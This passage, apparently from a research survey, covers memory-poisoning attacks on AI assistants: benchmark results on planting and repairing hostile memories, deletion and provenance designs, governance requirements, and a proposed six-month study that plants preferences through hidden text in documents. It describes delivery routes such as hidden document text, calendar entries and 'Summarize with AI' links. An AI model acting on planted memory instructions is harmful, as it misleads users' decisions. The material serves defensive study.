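These are research designs, and their proofs don't show that any assistant on the market meets the conditions they depend on. But tracking where text came from might have helped against Rehberger's delayed attack on Gemini, because the system could still have treated the hostile instruction as untrusted when the user replied.

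### Removing a planted memory

Repair should remove the hostile content and keep everything else, but these aims can conflict. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured both in *MEMSECBENCH*. They wrote 310 cases about office work, daily life, and code and science. In one illustration, a supplier's document gives payment details valid only until 30 June, but the agent stores them without the date and later pays an obsolete account.

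The researchers ran every case once in each of 24 configurations, which combined two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models. After an attack had planted its content, they made two copies of the poisoned memory. They gave the agent a normal task with one copy, to see whether the hostile memory had its intended effect, and asked the agent to repair the other.

On average, the hostile content persisted in 84.2% of cases and the full attack succeeded in 50.3%. The biggest drop came between recall and adoption. Agents recalled the content in 76.1% of cases, but it shaped their decisions in only 53.7%. These rates cover several routes of attack, including some in which the attacker speaks to the agent as a user would, so they don't measure attacks through documents alone.

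In the repair tests, agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases, kept every required harmless memory in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. About a third of the successful removals therefore also destroyed at least one harmless memory that should have been kept. If an evaluation counted only removals, an agent that wiped its entire memory would get a perfect score.

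Repair varied far more than resistance to attack. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5. "Attack succeeded" is a share of all 310 cases. "Repaired" is a share of the poisoned cases only, which numbered from 196 to 297 depending on the configuration.

| Memory system | OpenClaw: attack succeeded | OpenClaw: repaired | Hermes: attack succeeded | Hermes: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 57.1% | 87.5% | 60.0% | 51.2% |
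| Mem0 | 43.5% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0 with graph | 41.0% | 86.7% | 59.4% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 53.5% | 93.3% | 46.8% | 24.0% |

The agent repaired 249 of 267 cases in OpenClaw but 64 of 267 in Hermes, with the same model and the same memory system, A-MEM, so a repair rate reported for A-MEM or GPT-5.5 alone would mean little. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

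The repair request was the same in every case and did not identify the hostile memory, so the agent had to work out what was wrong. A user who points to a suspicious entry might get better results. The researchers judged most outcomes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also one of the models under test. Its judgments agreed with those of two human annotators on about 91% of 500 sampled records.

### What outlives a deleted entry

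Deleting the right entry may not end the problem, because its content can remain in summaries, search indexes, logs and the agent's current plans. The study of distilled skills that Lin and colleagues cite found this with derived skills, and *FORGETMENOT* found it with personal data in commercial agents.

LinEra, a 2026 prototype, is designed to delete a memory and everything derived from it. When the memory writer produces a new memory, LinEra records every source that was available to the writer. Deleting a source then makes the protected contents of the memories derived from it unreadable, even to someone who later obtains the store and its current keys. This guarantee depends on the usual cryptographic assumptions and covers only memories whose derivation was recorded.

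Deleting part of a conversation erases more of the memories derived from it when the memory writer reads more text at once. In tests on ten long conversations, the researchers deleted 1% of the turns. This erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the writer had summarised whole sessions, because each summary depended on every turn in its session, but only 3.8% when it had worked from four turns at a time. Before the system had rebuilt any summaries, a score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 in the whole-session version and from 31.8 to 30.7 in the four-turn version. A developer who expects to need deletion later has a reason to base each summary on only a few turns.

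ChronoMem restores the whole memory store from an earlier snapshot, which avoids having to search for memories derived from the malicious one. The user loses legitimate memories saved since the snapshot, and the system has to know when the attack happened. ChronoMem also doesn't cover effects outside the store, such as an email the agent has already sent. A more selective method traces which actions depended on a faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes the rest. It improved immediate recovery and reduced the cost, but some faults came back.

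Testers can also mistake a failed search for successful deletion. The MemCut benchmark therefore tests both the assistant's ordinary retrieval and a model given the surviving records directly. AfterDeleteBench compares an agent that saw a secret and deleted it with one that never saw it. In a hypothetical case where the first agent reveals the secret in 30% of tests and the second in 28%, the deleted memory adds only two percentage points, but the secret is still badly exposed.

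### Five requirements for governing memory

Lin and colleagues turn these problems into five requirements that an auditor could test:

- *Write authorisation*: every stored entry has an authenticated source that had permission to write it.
- *Provenance visibility*: an authorised auditor can trace every entry to its origin, through any merging or summarising.
- *Principal-scoped retrieval*: a search returns only entries that the person or agent asking may see.
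- *Rollbackability*: the system keeps recovery points and can restore them under current rules on deletion and access.
- *Verified forgetting*: after deletion, the chance of recovering the content stays below a stated limit.

The fourth has to deal with a conflict between recovery and privacy. If a user deletes her medical history on Tuesday and the company restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday, the history comes back. The requirement therefore reads:

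*L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))*

Here *Mₜ* is the current memory, *Mₜ₀* is the memory at the recovery point, and *L* selects the live entries and leaves out the audit logs. *Pₜ* applies current deletions and access rules to the old entries. After recovery, the live entries must match the old live entries with those deletions and rules applied.

Verified forgetting sets a limit, *ε*, on the probability that a test query exposes deleted content:

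*Pr[exposed] ≤ ε*

A test's result applies only to the queries and routes of access that the tester chose. If 300 independent queries expose nothing, the true rate of exposure for queries of that kind is probably below 1%, but a cleverer kind of query might succeed more often.

Authorising a write to memory also does not establish that its content is true. A "Summarize with AI" link submits its request as the user's own message, so a system could correctly record the user as the source, approve the write and store an advertisement. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the check is only as good as its admission policy, and that acting on a stored value requires separate checks of its factual basis and of permission to act.

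Lin and colleagues found no system that had passed an audit against all five criteria in the work they reviewed. They also compared the published designs of two memory systems, Mem0 and MemOS. The 2025 Mem0 paper describes how the system tracks changes but doesn't specify write authorisation or rollback. The MemOS design, which shares authors with the survey, describes provenance records, access scopes and snapshots. Lin and colleagues say testers would still have to check whether these work under attack and whether deletion reaches derived copies.

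An assistant that remembered almost nothing could easily meet most of the requirements. Lin and colleagues therefore add a test of usefulness. The evaluator decides in advance on a minimum score for tasks that need memory, and this minimum must be higher than the same assistant's score with its memory switched off.

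## Questions no published study has answered

Most experiments on attacks and defences measure what an assistant does in conditions the researchers chose. Security specialists make broader claims. Rob O'Connor of Insight, for example, warns in IT Pro that the effects of memory poisoning may stay hidden for weeks or months, and he expects attackers to influence agents gradually. Testing either claim would require observing real products, and in some cases real people, for a long time.

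### How many people have a planted memory

There appears to be no published estimate of how many users have an assistant with a planted memory. Microsoft counted 50 manipulative prompts, but these were attempts, and nobody knows how many of them reached an assistant's memory.

Two studies of donated data show how outsiders could produce an estimate. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT users requested copies of their data under European law and gave their histories to the researchers, who found 2,050 memory entries. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but they were studying the privacy of health information, not attacks.

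Zaman and Hoque classed over 95% of memory updates as automatic because the user's preceding message contained no request to remember anything. An entry planted through a document would usually be classed as automatic too. To find planted entries, researchers would have to check whether each automatic entry came from the user's own words or from a file, web page or email in the same conversation. Software removed names and locations from the donated text to protect the donors, and it may also have removed the names of companies an attacker wanted to promote.

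If researchers checked all 1,057 histories and found no planted entries, the true share of similar users with planted entries could still be as high as 0.28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). *FORGETMENOT* gives a figure of about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.28% of them would be about 2.5 million people.

### Whether it lasts in a product that keeps changing

Tests of how long planted memories last usually count sessions rather than weeks or months. In Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time with up to eight sessions between planting and use.

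*When Malicious Instructions Persist* tested planted memories after agents had answered up to five questions about harmless sources. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, an attack delivered through a calendar succeeded in 96.7% of tests at first and 93.3% at the end. The success rate of an attack delivered through a form fell from 86.7% to 50.0%. These percentages are consistent with 30 tests each. The delivery route may therefore affect how long a planted memory lasts, so results for one route may not apply to another.

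None of these tests included a change to the product. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT has had three memory designs since 2024: a list of saved memories, that list combined with an early version of a process called dreaming, and a much revised version of dreaming in 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents the latest version as a response to problems including outdated and incorrect memories. An entry planted under one design might disappear under the next, or the new process might merge it into a summary where the user is less likely to recognise it.

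OpenAI also wants memory to stay current, for example by recognising on Sunday that a birthday party planned for Saturday is over. A planted claim about an event might expire in the same way, while a planted preference might last longer because it has no date. This is only an inference from the design.

Replacing the model may not remove the danger either. Lin and colleagues note that in the study by Das and others, a later agent could pick up misaligned goals from stored state even if it was a different model. In *MemoryDojo*, attack text optimised against GPT-5.6 Luna also worked on three other models. But each *MemoryDojo* run used the same model throughout, so the benchmark doesn't show what happens when a developer changes the model behind an already poisoned memory store.

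### What users can see, and whether they notice

*FORGETMENOT* provides the best evidence about profiles that users can't fully inspect. In June and July 2026, its researchers created free accounts with five assistants for two invented users, each with 83 personal details. They mentioned the details in ordinary conversations, deleted the chat histories and compared what the memory settings showed with what the assistant revealed when asked about each detail. Later they also deleted the stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked again.

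| Assistant | Details visible in settings (of 83) | Details revealed by specific questions (of 83) | Answers that revealed a detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 23.8% |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 0.6% |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | 13.4% |

For every assistant except Claude, asking specific questions revealed more than the settings did. Google began showing users their Gemini profile only in November, after the study. OpenAI suggests that ChatGPT users who want more than the summary ask the model, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. That could help someone who suspects a particular false memory, but a user who suspects nothing has no reason to ask whether her assistant thinks she prefers a certain investment fund.

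The deletion figures are less certain. The researchers chose unusual details that an assistant would be unlikely to guess, but it could easily guess gender correctly, for example. The results also varied between experiments. In accounts that had received the details in a different way, Copilot revealed them in only 1.9% of answers after deletion.

In those accounts, the invented user pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with it. Copilot stored 65.1% of the details, up from 39.8% in ordinary conversations, and Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%. Wording in pasted text can therefore cause real products to save information, even if the user wanted only a summary. But the details were the invented user's own, so the study doesn't show whether the products would accept a stranger's false claim, or whether that claim would affect later advice.

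There also appears to be no published study in which researchers planted a memory and recorded whether the user found it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on another kind of manipulation, offers a useful method. It tests warnings about manipulative replies, and measures separately whether people recognise the manipulation and whether they choose the option it favours. Separate measures are useful because a person might notice an odd recommendation and accept it anyway, or reject it without suspecting anything.

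But in that experiment, 10 of the assistant's 28 replies were manipulative, whereas a planted memory might affect one answer in several weeks. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests whether labeling manipulative messages reduces how much people's beliefs change during a 30-minute study. Its participants talk to a chatbot designed to manipulate them, so the study is a poor guide to whether people notice one false entry in the memory of an otherwise helpful assistant.

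### Real decisions and slow influence

A changed answer does harm only if someone acts on it. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers would need to know how many people followed the advice and how many of them would have made the same choice without it. In a hypothetical example, a planted memory changes which product the assistant recommends to 50 of 100 users. Twenty of them buy the recommended product, but five of those would have bought it anyway, so the attack has changed 15 decisions.

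Without measurements of what people do in response to these attacks, estimates of harm are guesses. *Invitation Is All You Need!* gives the example of a planted instruction that makes Gemini always recommend investing in a Kickstarter project, yet rates the financial impact of false information in memory as negligible. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief commits millions to the wrong supplier. The two accounts differ because each team made its own assumptions about what people would do.

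Research suggests that people follow AI advice in some cases but not in others. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another study, people rarely adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. A preference planted in an assistant's memory might therefore have more influence if the assistant can justify its recommendation on other grounds.

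The claim about slow manipulation is harder to test. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants became more willing to follow the chatbot's advice over time, whether or not it had personal information about them. A study of gradual influence would need a comparison group with no planted memories, because otherwise this increase could be mistaken for the effect of an attack.

The trial also lost almost 10% of its participants between the first session and the fifth. A months-long study would probably lose many more. If people who noticed strange advice were more likely to leave, the results from those who stayed would make the attack look harder to detect than it was.

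### Memory and long contexts together

A long conversation could make a planted memory more dangerous by weakening the model's safeguards, or less dangerous by adding so much other text that the model ignores the memory. Separate experiments on memory and on conversation length can't show which effect is stronger, because the two factors may interact.

Researchers could test this with four groups and compare how often the attack succeeds in each:

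*Interaction = (B − L) − (M − N)*

Here *N* is the success rate with neither a planted memory nor a long context, *M* is the rate with the memory alone, *L* is the rate with the long context alone, and *B* is the rate with both. Suppose the rates are 5%, 15%, 10% and 40%. The memory adds 10 percentage points in a short context and 30 in a long one, so the interaction is 20 points. A negative interaction would mean that the long context had weakened the planted memory's effect.

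Conversation length could also affect what gets stored, because a long conversation may trigger compaction, and the resulting summary may keep a claim the attacker repeated. To test the effect of length alone, researchers would have to repeat the claim equally often in short and long conversations.

### Why these studies are difficult

Developers hold the most useful data because they can compare memories across accounts and see when each memory changed. Outsiders depend on users who donate their histories.

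The tests that developers publish may also not measure resistance to planted memories. OpenAI lists three goals for ChatGPT's memory: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current. An assistant that reliably followed a planted preference could score well on the second goal. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5's safeguards are more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but this is not evidence about planted memories.

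Products can also change or become unavailable during a study. *FORGETMENOT* initially selected nine assistants but tested only five. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features, Grok's bot detection prevented reliable automation, and Mistral's free service allowed only about 25 messages a day. The companies' APIs didn't include long-term memory, so the researchers had to automate the websites and log in by hand. Usage limits stretched about 400 hours of data collection over two months.

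Researchers who automate a website or open many accounts under invented names also need to find out whether the terms of use allow it, and what legal protection they would have if the developer objected. An agreement with the developer could resolve both questions. But the developer would then know about the test, and might treat those accounts differently or ask for control over what the researchers publish.

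A further problem with planting memories in real people's accounts is that a false entry could affect a decision about money or health. Pulipaka and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they focused on controlled evaluation rather than use in the field. Researchers couldn't promise to undo the damage, since some information in *FORGETMENOT* remained recoverable after deletion. Consent is essential, but people who know their assistant may hold a false memory are more likely to look for one.

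### A six-month study with test accounts

Test accounts would avoid most of the ethical problems. A feasible study could follow 180 accounts on one product, divided into 60 matched sets of three. The accounts in each set would belong to the same invented user and have the same conversations, except in how they received six harmless preferences, such as a liking for one of several similar brands of notebook:

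- The *attacked* account opens six documents, each with hidden text that tries to plant one preference.
- The *clean* account opens the same documents without the hidden text.
- The *stated* account opens the clean documents, and its user tells the assistant about the six preferences directly.

On each account, the user would have 20 ordinary conversations before opening the documents, because an empty memory can make an attack look more effective. The user would then have one conversation a week for 26 weeks, and in weeks 1, 4, 8, 13, 20 and 26 would ask for a recommendation on one of the six subjects.

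The researchers would ask about each subject only once, because the question and its answer could create or renew a memory. They would also vary the order of the subjects between sets so that an unusually persuasive preference didn't always come up in the same week. They could record the memory settings every month without starting a conversation.

Half of the sets should start eight weeks after the others. If planted memories stop working on the same date in both halves, a product update is the likely cause. If they stop working after the same amount of time, the system is probably forgetting or replacing them as part of normal operation.

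The study would need 9,360 conversations, 52 per account. At the rate in *FORGETMENOT*, they would take a little under 1,000 hours of automated work. Even if ten sets were lost, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 25% in how often the assistant recommended the planted option.

The test questions have to be about the subjects of the planted memories. In *MemoryDojo*, attacks affected at most 5.3% of all later tasks once the memory held ordinary content. At that rate, an attack tested with a question on a random subject would succeed in about three of 60 accounts, too few to distinguish from chance.

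The researchers should decide in advance how to interpret the results. The invented examples below show how many of 60 accounts received the planted recommendation in week 26.

| Attacked | Clean | Stated | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 20 | Planted preferences last six months and work almost as well as genuine ones |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | The product keeps genuine preferences, but planted ones have no detectable effect |
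| 3 | 3 | 4 | Neither kind of preference has much effect after six months |
| 18 | 17 | 19 | The assistant recommends this option anyway, so the test says little about memory |

If the attacked and clean accounts differed by at least 20 percentage points in week 26, and chance could not explain the difference, the result would support the claim in the threat models that planted memories last. A result would count against that claim if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a difference of 10 points or more while stated preferences still had a clear effect. The second row meets this condition because its interval runs from about −8 to +8 points. Such a result would still not rule out an attack that works on one account in 20.

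The analysis should include every attacked account, even those that never stored the planted preference. The earlier tests and the monthly records would help show whether an attack failed at the start or faded later. The researchers should also use several attack texts, in case a developer blocks one just before the study begins.

Test accounts can't show whether people notice a planted memory or act on it. A smaller study could give volunteers new accounts, warn them that the memory might contain errors, and plant a harmless preference in half of the accounts. The researchers would record who corrected or deleted the entry and what each person bought with a small sum from the study. If few of the warned volunteers found the entry, that would strongly support the assumption that ordinary users would miss it, but if most found it, that would be much weaker evidence about people who had received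 no warning.
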